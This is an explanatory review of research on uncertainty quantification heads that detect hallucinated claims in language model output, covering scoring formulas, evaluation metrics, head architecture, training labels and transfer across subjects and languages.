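# Pre-trained uncertainty heads for detecting hallucinations: the work of Artem Shelmanov and colleagues

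## Hallucinations, uncertainty scores and how detectors are measured

Hallucinations are false or fabricated statements in a large language model's output. An uncertainty quantification (UQ) head is a small neural network that researchers attach to the model to estimate how likely each statement is to be false. In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) built heads that detect hallucinations using numbers the model already computes while generating text.

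Artem Shelmanov is a senior research scientist in natural language processing at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. He received his doctorate in 2015 for a thesis on parsing text for information retrieval, according to MBZUAI's *Safety of Deploying NLP Models*. Shelmanov writes on his website that he leads a team working on uncertainty quantification (UQ), which means scoring how likely a model's output is to be wrong. He names healthcare and finance as areas where such scores matter. The team also maintains LM-Polygraph, a software library of UQ methods. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) used the library to compare these methods in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*.

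*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) includes a model's short biography of Madonna. Most of it is right, but it wrongly credits her with 20 Grammy Awards, stating this in the same tone as her date of birth. A single score for the whole text would be of little use here, so the team splits an answer into atomic claims, which are single checkable statements tied to the words that express them, and scores each one. In the biographies they collected from several models, between 6 and 29 percent of the claims were false or unsupported.

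### Detection instead of elimination

Shelmanov explained why he works on detection in MBZUAI's article *A new approach to identify LLM hallucinations* (August 23, 2024). He said it is "mathematically impossible to prevent hallucinations in all cases" because of the way developers design and train the models. He based this claim on theoretical analyses but did not name any. The 2024 paper he co-wrote cites one such analysis, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarizes another, a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that treats the model and the truth as computable functions and shows that no language model can agree with the truth on every input.

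Because such a proof concerns preventing hallucinations "in all cases", it does not establish how often a model will go wrong on the questions people actually ask. Kalai returned to the subject a year after Shelmanov's remark, with an analysis that leaves more room for prevention. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that errors arise in training wherever a model cannot distinguish false statements from facts, and that they persist because most tests reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty. They propose changing how the leading benchmarks award points. If they are right, developers could remove some hallucinations by rewarding "I don't know", and Shelmanov's point supports having detectors without implying that hallucination rates cannot fall.

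An uncertainty score can be used to decide when a model should abstain. In a workshop talk, Maxim Panov, a colleague of Shelmanov's at MBZUAI, describes a rule that shows the answer if its score is below a threshold and otherwise prints "I don't know". For a long text, the team prefers to highlight doubtful claims and let the reader check them.

Panov (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Generative Language Models*, illustrates two ways of scoring an answer with a model that answers "Toronto" when asked for the capital of Canada. An external verifier checks the answer against a search index, a database or another language model. An uncertainty estimator uses only information from the model that wrote the answer, such as the probabilities it gave to its words, its internal activations, or further answers to the same question. Preslav Nakov, another co-author, told MBZUAI that external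 checking takes a lot of computation, whereas the model already produces the probabilities when it generates the text.

External checkers can also be wrong. Fadeeva and colleagues had two annotators use Wikipedia to label 100 claims from one model's biographies, then ran FactScore, an automatic checker that retrieves Wikipedia passages and asks ChatGPT to judge each claim. FactScore agreed with the annotators on 77.2 percent of the claims. The researchers' own uncertainty score, which had no access to Wikipedia, separated false claims from true ones slightly better than FactScore did. The sample contained only about 30 false claims, so the result supports calling the score competitive with FactScore but not better.

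### Uncertainty and falsehood

The internal approach assumes that language models encode information about their own limitations and that a detector can extract it with little computation. Shelmanov and colleagues state this assumption openly, and it has some independent support. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites 2022 work by Kadavath and colleagues, who found that larger models give reasonably well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice and true/false questions, meaning that the probabilities roughly match how often the answers are right.

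Even so, an uncertainty score measures a property of the model, and falsehood is a relation between a sentence and the world. The two can come apart in both directions, and Fadeeva and colleagues print examples of each. On their scale 0 means no uncertainty and 1 the maximum. The claim "Van Gogh was a pastor", which the annotators marked false, scored 0.141: a confident error. The claim that Heisenberg was appointed director of the Max Planck Institute, which they marked true, scored 1.0: a hesitant truth. Any threshold low enough to catch the first would flag the second as well. (FactScore, as it happens, got both wrong.)

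How often this happens depends heavily on the task. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 uncertainty estimators on three open models and four tasks in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* On short factual questions, most estimators separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well or better. On tasks that required staying faithful to a supplied document, many did little better than chance. The models were small and fairly old, and the scores covered whole responses instead of single claims, so the numbers do not apply directly to UQ heads. The results are still evidence against treating uncertainty as a general-purpose hallucination detector.

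Shelmanov and colleagues acknowledge two limits of uncertainty heads. If someone has trained a model to give misinformation, it will be confident in its deceptive answers, and the head cannot solve that problem. Some models also lack the capacity to represent the limits of their knowledge, so the head has incomplete information. The 2024 paper adds two more cases, false training data and events after the model's training cutoff. A trained detector may find patterns that raw probabilities don't capture, but only where something inside the model differs between its true and false claims.

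### Four unsupervised scores

The team compares its heads with several unsupervised scores, which need no training on labelled errors. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every candidate for the next token a probability. The four scores that recur in the experiments all start from these probabilities.

The claim "He moved to Boston" serves as an example here, with invented probabilities for its last three tokens. After "He", the model assigns 0.80 to "moved" and 0.20 to "relocated". After "moved", it assigns 0.95 to "to" and 0.05 to "in", which would have begun a date. After "to", it assigns 0.40 to "Boston", 0.35 to "Chicago" and 0.25 to "Denver".

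**Maximum claim probability** (MCP) multiplies the probabilities of the tokens that the model actually wrote and subtracts the product from 1. For a claim $C$ with tokens $x_j$, where $x_{<j}$ is all the text before token $j$:

$$\mathrm{MCP}(C) = 1 - \prod_{j \in C} P(x_j \mid x_{<j})$$

The product is 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.304, so the score is about 0.70. Despite the name, a higher score means more uncertainty. The score's weakness is that it rises as the text gets longer. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give a score of 0.40, although each token was nearly certain.

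**Perplexity** corrects for length. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the probabilities that the model gave to the claim's $n$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{Perp}(C) = \frac{1}{\sqrt[n]{p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_n}}$$

The lowest possible value is 1, for complete certainty. The Boston claim comes to 1.49 and the ten-token claim to 1.05.

**Token entropy** takes in the alternatives as well as the chosen token. At each position it measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the candidates $v$:

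$$H_j = -\sum_{v} P(v \mid x_{<j}) \log P(v \mid x_{<j})$$

With natural logarithms, the entropies at the three positions are 0.50, 0.20 and 1.08. They can be combined into one score by taking the maximum, 1.08, or the mean, 0.59. Fadeeva and colleagues took the maximum because it worked noticeably better in early trials. The UQ head paper is inconsistent about which one was used. In their May 2025 preprint, Shelmanov and colleagues label the entropy row of the results "Mean Token Entropy". In the final version, the tables label the same figures "Max Token Entropy", but the list of baselines in the text still has "Mean".

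The 0.20 on "relocated" raises all three scores, which is a defect because "He relocated to Boston" is exactly as true as "He moved to Boston". Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about wording, about which fact to mention next, and about the fact itself, which is the only kind that bears on truth.

**Claim Conditioned Probability** (CCP) tries to isolate it. At each word the method takes the model's ten likeliest alternatives and substitutes them one by one. A second, much smaller model then compares each new version with the original. This is a natural language inference model, which labels a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Entailment means that the alternative changes only the wording. Contradiction means that it is a rival fact of the same kind. Neutral means that the sentence has turned to some other matter, and CCP drops that alternative altogether.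 The score for a word is

$$\mathrm{CCP}(x_j) = \frac{\text{total probability of entailing alternatives}}{\text{total probability of entailing and contradicting alternatives}}$$

where the original word counts among the entailing ones. Function words such as "to" automatically get 1. For the whole claim one multiplies the word scores and subtracts the product from 1, as with MCP. In the Boston example "relocated" joins "moved" and the first word scores 1.0. "Boston" stays at 0.40, since Chicago and Denver are real rivals. The claim's uncertainty is therefore 0.60, all of it about the city.

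Panov shows the same step with real probabilities, using a sentence about a man who died in a plane crash "in 1928". The model gave "1928" a probability of 36.5 percent. The other years shown totalled 29.1 percent, including 21.1 percent for 1930, and "Norway" got 8.0 percent. CCP leaves out "Norway" because it would give the place of his death instead of the year, so the score for "1928" is 36.5 / (36.5 + 29.1), or about 0.56.

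CCP detects false claims modestly better than maximum probability does. Fadeeva and colleagues report the gain as ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen false claim scores higher than a randomly chosen true one, where 0.5 is guessing. For the model Vicuna 13b, with FactScore's verdicts as the labels, CCP reached 0.66 and maximum probability 0.60. The extra model that CCP uses lengthened the running time by 3 to 8 percent. Yet Shelmanov told MBZUAI that the method was not yet efficient enough for large-scale use. The timing leaves out the splitting of text into claims, for which the experiments used GPT-4, and this may partly explain his assessment.

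Sampling methods have the model answer the same question several times. Semantic entropy measures how the probability spreads over groups of answers with the same meaning. "Paris is the capital of France" and "France's capital is Paris" fall into one group, so this method also ignores differences in wording. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, note that repeated sampling often gives more reliable estimates but requires running the model again for every sample. Sampling is also harder to apply to long texts, because two biographies of the same person may make entirely different claims, leaving nothing to compare a given claim with.

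### Precision, recall and the base rate

To compare detectors, the team ranks all claims in a test set from most to least uncertain and checks where the false ones appear in the ranking. If a user flags claims from the top down, precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, and recall is the share of all false claims flagged so far.

| Claims flagged | Latest claim | Precision | Recall |
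|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | false | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | false | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 4 | true | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 | true | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 6 | true | 0.33 | 1.00 |

PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes the ranking as one number. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at each false claim in the list, which here gives (0.50 + 0.67) / 2, or 0.58. A perfect ranking scores 1. This one scores lower only because a true but uncertain claim is ranked first.

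As Agnimo and colleagues point out, a detector that gave every claim the same score would have a PR-AUC equal to the base rate, the share of claims that are false. For this list that is 0.33. Suppose the answer had contained three true claims for each true one in the table, at the same places in the ranking. The false claims would then be fourth and fifth out of fourteen, and the PR-AUC would fall to (0.25 + 0.40) / 2, or 0.33. The detector would be no worse at telling true claims from false ones, and its ROC-AUC would be unchanged. A constant score would also get 0.33 on the short list, but only 0.14 on the long one.

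FactScore marked 21.8 percent of Vicuna 13b's claims as unsupported, so CCP's PR-AUC of 0.24 for that model is barely above the base rate. Maximum probability's PR-AUC of 0.18 is below the base rate, which is hard to reconcile with its ROC-AUC of 0.60. The authors may have averaged the PR-AUC over subsets with different base rates.

It also matters which class a paper counts as positive. Kang and colleagues describe PR-AUC with correct outputs as the positive class, whereas Shelmanov and colleagues use unsupported claims. In their English biographies by Mistral 7B, the base rate of unsupported claims is 0.29. Counting supported claims as positive would raise the base rate to 0.71, and a random detector's PR-AUC would rise with it. The base rate also varies by topic, and is 0.10 for the same model's answers about movies. It varies by model too, because each model makes different mistakes in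 its answers. Gemma 2 9B, given the same kind of biography prompts, has a base rate of 0.13.

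## How a UQ head is built and trained

A UQ head learns from labelled examples which internal patterns accompany false claims, whereas the unsupervised scores are fixed formulas. Shelmanov and colleagues illustrate the head's scoring with a sentence that repeats the false claim about Madonna's 20 Grammy Awards and also credits her with a Golden Globe. The head gives the Grammy claim a score of 0.91 and the Golden Globe claim 0.31, where 1 is the most suspect.

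### What the head reads

Mistral 7B, the model in most of the experiments, is a transformer with 32 layers, and each layer contains 32 attention heads. While the model produces a token, every attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far, and a high weight means that it draws heavily on that token. (The shared word "head" is unfortunate. The 1,024 attention heads are parts of the language model, and the UQ head is an addition that reads their weights.)

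For each token $t_i$, the UQ head collects the weights on the $k$ tokens just before it, from every attention head $q$ in every layer $l$:

$$F_{\mathrm{att}}(t_i) = \{\alpha^{q,l}_{i,\,i-j}\}, \quad j = 1,\dots,k;\; q = 1,\dots,Q;\; l = 1,\dots,L$$

The best window for Mistral was $k = 2$. If every word is one token, the attention features for "Awards" are its weights on "Grammy" and "20" from each attention head. Mistral has 1,024 attention heads, so each token has 1,024 × 2 = 2,048 attention features. At the start of a text, zeros replace the weights for missing earlier tokens. Llama 3.1 8B also has 1,024 attention heads but did best with a window of five, which gives 5,120 features per token.

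The second group of features consists of the logarithms of the $m$ highest probabilities at that position:

$$F_{\mathrm{prob}}(t_i) = \{\log P(t \mid x, t_{<i}) : t \in \mathrm{top}_m\}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt. For "20", these values would show whether the model gave one number a much higher probability than the others or gave several numbers almost equal probabilities, but not which numbers they were. Nothing in either group identifies a word, so the UQ head scores the claim about Grammy Awards without access to its text. This makes it at least plausible that a head trained on biographies could work on other subjects.

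Many earlier detectors instead used hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes for a token. Hidden states carry a lot of information about the topic. In MBZUAI's *Truth from uncertainty* (2025), Shelmanov said that a detector trained on them "tends to memorize which topics it handles well and which it doesn't". The team's comparison of feature sets is consistent with this.

According to the same article, attention maps show whether the model is focused on the prompt or on its own output, and too much attention to the output may be a sign of hallucination. An earlier detector, Lookback Lens, uses this idea by computing the share of each attention head's attention that goes to the prompt. The explanation fits the UQ head poorly because, from the third token of an answer onward, a window of two tokens contains only the model's own output. The head therefore has no direct measure of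 how much later tokens attend to the prompt. What it learns from attention must come mostly from how strongly neighbouring tokens depend on each other.

### From features to a score

The two groups together form the token's feature vector $F(t)$. A fully connected layer shrinks it, for Mistral from a little over 2,048 numbers to 768:

$$\tilde f_t = \mathrm{FC}_{\mathrm{proj}}(F(t))$$

The Madonna sentence contains several claims, and the head has to know which one to score. It therefore adds a trainable vector $E$ to the tokens of the claim $c$ and leaves the others alone:

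$$\tilde f_{t,c} = \tilde f_t + E \cdot \mathbf{1}(t \in c)$$

The last factor is 1 for tokens inside the claim and 0 elsewhere. In the first claim it is 1 for "20", "Grammy" and "Awards", and in the second for "Golden" and "Globe". Because these values differ between claims, the head has to process the text again for every claim. The language model, which takes far more compute than the head, runs only once.

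The marked vectors then pass through a small transformer encoder, with two layers for Mistral and one for Gemma 2. Each layer updates a token's vector with information from the other tokens in the prompt and the answer. The authors credit this step with making the short attention window sufficient, because the encoder can assemble longer patterns by itself. Its outputs are vectors $h_{t,c}$, and the head averages those that belong to the claim:

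$$h_c = \frac{1}{|c|} \sum_{t \in c} h_{t,c}$$

A two-layer classifier reduces this average to one number, and a sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, squeezes that number between 0 and 1:

$$u_c = \sigma(\mathrm{MLP}(h_c))$$

A raw output of 2.31 becomes 0.91 for the Grammy claim, and −0.80 becomes 0.31 for the Golden Globe claim. In their preprint, Shelmanov and colleagues report that the whole head has around 10 million parameters, roughly 1/700 as many as Mistral 7B.

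### The loss, and what 0.91 means

During training the team freezes the language model and changes only the parameters of the head. The model therefore writes exactly the same text with the head as without it. The training procedure minimizes the binary cross-entropy, averaged over the labelled claims:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,v \log u_c + (1-v)\log(1-u_c)\,\right]$$

In this formula, $v$ must be 1 for a hallucination and 0 for a true claim, although the paper calls $v$ the claim's "ground-truth veracity", which suggests the reverse. If $v$ were 1 for a true claim, training would push $u_c$ toward 1 for true claims, but the paper defines $u_c$ as the probability that the claim is a hallucination. Ghassabi, Baradaran Kashani and colleagues (2026), who used the same framework to build heads for two Persian medical models, describe the original implementation's labels the same way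 in *Gaokerena*. With these labels, a score of 0.91 gives a loss of 0.09 for the false Grammy claim and would give a loss of 2.41 for a true claim.

True claims greatly outnumber false ones, so the team also let the loss count each false claim more than once. They tried weights of 1, 3, 4 and 5, and they list this weight among the settings that mattered most. Any weight above 1 inflates the scores. Suppose that claims with a certain internal pattern are false with probability $p$, and that false claims have weight $w$. The loss is then lowest at

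$$u = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}$$

With $w = 4$, a claim with a 20 percent chance of being false would ideally get a score of 0.50, and a score of 0.91 would correspond to about a 72 percent chance.

The paper's tables give neither the chosen weight nor any measure of calibration, so the output is best read as a ranking score. The Grammy claim is more suspect than the Golden Globe claim, but 0.91 should not be read as a 91 percent chance of error until the scores have been compared with observed error rates. The inflation leaves PR-AUC unchanged, but it affects the colours a reader sees on a screen. The paper's sample texts show claims in green below 0.2 and in red from 0.6 upward, and with a weight of 4 the red zone would begin at a 27 percent chance of error. Ghassabi and colleagues call their heads' output calibrated, but they used weights of 4.64 and 4.53 and also report no calibration measure.

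### Training on the model's own mistakes

To get examples, the team had each language model write 3,300 biographies. They chose relatively famous people so that the model would get some facts right but still make a fair number of mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-4o then split the answers into atomic claims and labelled each one as supported, unsupported or unknown. "Unknown" is for general remarks whose truth is not worth checking. To label a claim, GPT-4o first reasoned about it at length and then reduced its answer to one word. According to the preprint, this worked substantially better than asking for the label directly.

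Mistral's biographies yielded 68,241 claims, of which 26.3 percent were labeled false. (The preprint reported 57,671 claims, and the final version does not explain the change.) Gemma 2 9B produced more claims, 83,716, but only 11.4 percent were labeled false, so Gemma's head had roughly 9,500 hallucinations to learn from, compared with 18,000 for Mistral's.

Labelling one model's biographies cost about $100, or some 0.15 cents per claim, and the project spent around $4,000 on such calls in total. Training one head, including the search for good settings, also took around 150 GPU hours on average. That search may not always be necessary. Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), whose team overlaps with the original one, used the same settings throughout when they trained heads for two other models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4, in the follow-up paper *Reasoning with Confidence*.

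Shelmanov and colleagues avoid creating examples by inserting errors into true sentences, which would be easier, because invented errors differ from the ones a model actually makes. If someone changed Madonna's birthplace to Oslo and ran the text through the model, the model would assign "Oslo" a very low probability. A detector trained on such examples could learn to equate false claims with very improbable ones, whereas the model's real hallucinations are made of words that were probable enough for it to generate.

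Training a head on another model's real errors causes a milder form of the same problem. The team had Gemma 2 process Mistral's labelled biographies token by token (forced decoding) and trained a head on the resulting features. On English biographies by Gemma 2, this head reached a PR-AUC of 0.435, against 0.461 for one trained on Gemma 2's own answers and 0.307 for CCP. The team calls the loss substantial and recommends a new training set for every model, but the gap of 0.026 is no larger than the standard deviation they report for Gemma 2's head on this test. If new labels are too expensive, another model's labelled answers look like a reasonable second choice.

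### How good are the labels?

The paper describes no search or reference text for GPT-4o to consult, so the labels apparently rest on what GPT-4o learned in training. A UQ head is trained to predict GPT-4o's verdicts, though it needs no external checker when in use. The test labels come from the same pipeline, so if GPT-4o consistently misjudges some kind of claim, a head that reproduces the error is scored as correct. The preprint warns that these labels may carry cultural and linguistic biases.

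The team compared GPT-4o's labels with manual ones on a small sample in each language. The last column below shows the accuracy of always answering "supported".

| Language | Claims checked | False claims | Accuracy of GPT-4o | Always "supported" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97 | 16.5% | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Russian | 275 | 15.6% | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Chinese | 100 | 35.0% | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| German | 98 | 19.4% | 0.83 | 0.81 |

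The English labels are mostly accurate. GPT-4o made about three errors, and the sample contained 16 false claims, so it must have caught at least 13 of them. With so few claims, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 0.91 to 0.99. In Chinese, too, GPT-4o does far better than the trivial labeller.

On the German sample, however, GPT-4o labelled only about two more claims correctly than if it had marked every claim true. It made about 17 errors on a sample with 19 false claims. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether it caught all 19 and wrongly flagged 17 true claims, or caught only two and raised no false alarms. The heads in the language experiments were trained only on English biographies, so the weak German labels didn't harm training, but they do make the German test scores less trustworthy. All four samples also come from Mistral 7B v0.1, an older version than the one used in the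 main experiments.

*MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of claims in English, French, Spanish and German, gives a better idea of how well GPT-4o works as a labeller. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed with each other at 0.75, and two human annotators agreed with each other at 0.80 on a sample. The researchers then discarded every answer in which the two models disagreed about any claim. On the remaining answers, the automatic labels agreed with the two humans at 0.82 and 0.85.

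So GPT-4o can label nearly as consistently as people. But Dentan and colleagues gave it passages from the relevant Wikipedia page, and their filter removed 39 percent of the claims, presumably the harder ones. The UQ head pipeline includes neither step. Dentan and colleagues also dropped a third, neutral label early on because it caused most of the disagreements between annotators. The "unknown" label in the UQ head pipeline may have a similar weakness, and the check in the table has no separate result for it.

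### What a user needs

The code is public under the MIT licence, and the team has released heads for several Mistral, Llama and Gemma 2 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A few lines of Python load the language model and its matching head and wrap them together. The usual command for generating text then also returns uncertainty scores.

The released heads differ greatly in file size. On Hugging Face, where the team shares its models, the weights of *uhead_claim_Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct* take up 82.7 MB. At four bytes per parameter, that is about 20 million parameters, in line with the "10 to 20 million" that Shelmanov gave MBZUAI. An earlier upload, *uqhead_Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2_v2*, takes up 1.14 GB, so the small footprint that the paper reports does not apply to older heads like this one.

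A head also needs access to the language model's internals. Companies that offer a model only through an online interface do not release its attention weights, so only they can attach a head to it. Even an open model's weights may be unavailable, because most current systems compute attention with FlashAttention, a fast method that never stores the full table of weights. Dentan and colleagues conclude that detectors based on attention are "inapplicable in most scenarios". That is somewhat too strong for a UQ head, which needs only a few weights per token. An engineer could in principle recompute those separately with custom code. MBZUAI's *ReProbe* describes a successor for checking reasoning steps that can read hidden states instead of attention weights and probabilities. This avoids the problem, but Shelmanov distrusts hidden states as features.

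The next step is to find the claims in the text, which the experiments did with GPT-4o. This is awkward because the method's appeal is that it doesn't need a second large model. Shelmanov and colleagues say that a small specialized model could find the claims with negligible computation, but they did not test one. Dentan and colleagues estimate that splitting a text with a large language model takes at least as much computation as generating it. Their own method instead cuts text at punctuation and common function words, which takes 0.2 percent of the generation time. The resulting fragments often make no sense on their own, and nobody has shown that a head trained on full claims can score them well.

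The team's token-level heads avoid the problem by scoring each token instead of each claim. The paper gives no separate results for them, and their scores are harder to interpret. According to Ghassabi and colleagues, each token in the training data gets the label of its claim. "Grammy" and "Awards" would then be labeled as hallucinated along with "20", although only the number is wrong.

Each language model needs its own UQ head. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers of 16 attention heads, so its tokens have 1,344 attention features, which doesn't match the input size of Mistral's UQ head. Even when the numbers match, as they would for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with equal windows, attention heads in the same position in the two models don't correspond to each other. Ghassabi and colleagues therefore had to train new UQ heads for their two Persian models. They first translated the English training set,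 but found that translation shifted the meaning of claims and made it less clear which tokens belonged to which claims. They then put 1,600 Persian medical questions to each model, had DeepSeek-V4-Flash label more than 50,000 claims from each, and trained a separate UQ head for each.

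## The authors' comparisons across subjects and languages

A detector trained on biographies could learn only which facts about people a model tends to get wrong. To check for this, Shelmanov and colleagues trained their uncertainty heads only on English biographies, then tested them on other subjects and in other languages.

### Test sets and rival detectors

The English tests cover biographies, cities, movies, inventions, books, artworks, landmarks and historical events. For each subject, the team had GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus list 100 famous examples, and asked the language model about each one with a fixed prompt such as "Tell me about the landmark [name]". Mistral 7B's answers contained between 2,128 and 2,568 claims per subject, which GPT-4o labelled the same way as the training claims. The other seven subjects played no part in training, or in choosing settings such as the learning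 rate, which the team did on held-out biographies. Everything on the lists is famous, so the results are little evidence about obscure people or places.

The team trained three rival supervised detectors on the same biographies:

- SAPLMA, which Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell introduced in 2023, feeds hidden states into a small three-layer network.
- Factoscope follows the choice of a token from layer to layer, recording for example how highly each layer ranks the token that the model finally writes.
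- Lookback Lens applies logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to its measure of attention to the prompt.

The team had to adapt all three methods to score single claims. For SAPLMA, they averaged the token scores over the claim. For Factoscope, they kept the features but replaced the original network with the transformer from their own head, so the "Factoscope" in the results is a UQ head with different inputs. Lookback Lens kept its linear classifier, so its gap to the UQ head reflects both weaker features and a weaker architecture, and the main comparison does not show how much each contributes.

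### Results by subject

The table gives the PR-AUC for Mistral 7B. The rival column shows whichever of the three trained detectors did best on that subject.

| Subject | Base rate | CCP | Best trained rival | UQ head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.291 | 0.496 | 0.611 (Factoscope) | 0.660 |
| Cities | 0.205 | 0.368 | 0.468 (Factoscope) | 0.487 |
| Movies | 0.099 | 0.267 | 0.344 (Factoscope) | 0.466 |
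| Inventions | 0.163 | 0.380 | 0.424 (Factoscope) | 0.485 |
| Books | 0.110 | 0.167 | 0.315 (Factoscope) | 0.395 |
| Artworks | 0.264 | 0.382 | 0.534 (SAPLMA) | 0.561 |
| Landmarks | 0.117 | 0.196 | 0.350 (SAPLMA) | 0.340 |
| Events | 0.113 | 0.171 | 0.295 (Lookback Lens) | 0.369 |

The UQ head beats CCP on every subject by at least 0.105, far more than chance would explain given standard deviations between 0.02 and 0.04. Its leads over the best competing trained method are less secure. They are no larger than the combined error of the two scores on cities and artworks, and are more than twice that error only on movies. Still, the head beats Factoscope and Lookback Lens on all eight subjects and SAPLMA on seven, which would be unlikely by chance. The team estimated the errors by bootstrapping (resampling the test data), so they don't include variation between training runs.

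The head scores lower on movies than on biographies in the last column, but this doesn't establish that movies are harder, because PR-AUC depends on the base rate and the two base rates are far apart. The head's score is 4.7 times the base rate for movies and 2.3 times for biographies, which reverses the order. This ratio isn't neutral either, because a perfect score of 1 would be 10.1 times the base rate for movies and only 3.4 times for biographies. The head covers 52 percent of the distance from the base rate to a perfect score for biographies and 41 percent for movies, which puts biographies ahead again. ROC-AUC would be a better guide, but the authors report only PR-AUC. Comparisons within a row are safe, since all the detectors there rank the same claims.

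A PR-AUC of 0.395 on books is more than double CCP's, but still modest for a reader. Averaged over all levels of recall, about six in ten flagged claims would be true.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B are similar but less one-sided. The UQ head leads on biographies (0.553, against 0.499 for Factoscope) and on five other subjects. It falls slightly behind Factoscope on inventions (0.379 against 0.393) and behind Lookback Lens on events (0.163 against 0.177), though both differences are within the error. The events result is more worrying because no detector does well there. The base rate is 0.092 and CCP reaches 0.140, so training on biographies helped the head very little. With Mistral, the score on events was 0.369, so how well a head transfers to a new subject evidently depends on the language model too.

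The team also took a head trained on biographies and tested it on three question-answering datasets. On SciQ, which contains science questions, it scored 0.359 against 0.314 for CCP. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, it scored 0.420 against 0.408 for perplexity, the best unsupervised method. On MedQUAD, which contains medical questions, it scored 0.555, slightly below maximum claim probability at 0.561. The main text mentions the two wins, but the MedQUAD result appears only in the appendix. The appendix table has no base rates, error estimates or other trained methods for comparison, so only the SciQ result looks like a clear gain. The MedQUAD result matters because healthcare is one of the uses Shelmanov has in mind.

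### Results by language

For the language tests, the team trained a head for Gemma 2 9B on English biographies and then asked the model for biographies in Russian, Chinese and German, again with 100 prompts each.

| Language | Base rate | Best unsupervised score | Best trained rival | UQ head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.133 | 0.307 (CCP) | 0.359 (Lookback Lens) | 0.457 |
| Russian | 0.337 | 0.493 (CCP) | 0.576 (Lookback Lens) | 0.581 |
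| Chinese | 0.226 | 0.444 (token entropy) | 0.479 (Lookback Lens) | 0.556 |
| German | 0.152 | 0.306 (CCP) | 0.391 (SAPLMA) | 0.455 |

The Russian score is high mostly because the base rate is high. The head covers 37 percent of the distance from the base rate to a perfect score in English and Russian, 43 percent in Chinese and 36 percent in German. It therefore seems to work about as well in the other languages as in English, although the German figure is based on the least accurate labels. In Russian the head leads Lookback Lens by only 0.005, well within the error, so the two are effectively tied.

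The published text gives the head's lead over the best unsupervised score as 9 points in Russian, 10 in Chinese and 13 in German, where a point is 0.01 of PR-AUC, but the final table gives 9, 11 and 15. The text's older figures match the May 2025 preprint, in which the head scored 0.54 in Chinese and 0.44 in German. MBZUAI repeated them in its article as gains over "other systems". That overstates the result, because the head's leads over the best trained rival in the final table are smaller, at 0.5 points in Russian, 7.7 in Chinese and 6.4 in German.

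Shelmanov told MBZUAI that the team was "quite surprised" by the transfer to other languages. He suggested that the patterns inside a model when it hallucinates may be similar whatever the language. His example was a detector trained on English biographies and applied to German or Chinese ones. The team reports tests that change either the language or the subject, but none that change both, such as a test on Chinese answers about movies.

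Two later studies of other detectors suggest that detectors do not always transfer this well. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, trained detectors on short English questions, such as ones about capitals, and tested them in German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. On the questions about capitals, a detector that read attention features had an average ROC-AUC of 0.80 in English, but only about 0.63 in German and 0.52 in Urdu, which is close to guessing. When the researchers added training examples in all the languages, the scores rose to 0.72 in German and 0.67 in Urdu. The models' internals therefore contained a usable signal in each language, but it differed enough from the English signal that a detector trained on English missed much of it.

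This is evidence against Shelmanov's explanation as a general rule, but not necessarily against his results. Datta and colleagues' detector was much simpler and used only the last layer at the first token of the answer. A UQ head uses every layer at every token of a long text and may find patterns that are more stable across languages.

Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, found that transfer depends heavily on the language model. They trained detectors for six models on English TruthfulQA questions and tested them on an Arabic translation. For Phi-4-mini, the English detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.78 on Arabic, as good as one trained on Arabic. For SILMA-9B, the score dropped from 0.79 with Arabic training to 0.43 with English training, which is worse than guessing. The Arabic test set had only about 190 questions, but a drop this large is unlikely to be noise. SILMA is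 an Arabic-optimized version of Gemma 2 9B, the model used in the UQ head's language tests, so even a model closely related to one that transfers well may need its own check.

The two teams also disagree about which features transfer best. In the Gemma 2 tests, the detectors that relied on hidden states did poorly in Chinese. SAPLMA scored 0.331 and Factoscope 0.350, both below plain token entropy. Alansari and colleagues found hidden states the most transferable of their three feature groups, ahead of attention and probabilities. However, they measured how much the hidden state changes from one layer to the next instead of using the raw vectors. This probably removes much of the information about topic that Shelmanov worries about. They also rescaled the features separately for each language, a correction the UQ head does not use.

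### Running cost

Shelmanov and colleagues timed the detectors on 800 Mistral 7B answers containing 18,852 claims. The UQ head added 4.9 percent to the running time, and CCP added 8.6 percent. The other trained detectors added between 4.7 and 6.1 percent, so the head scored better than they did with about the same running time. The head also needs 40 MB of graphics memory, compared with 1,546 MB for the language inference model that CCP uses.

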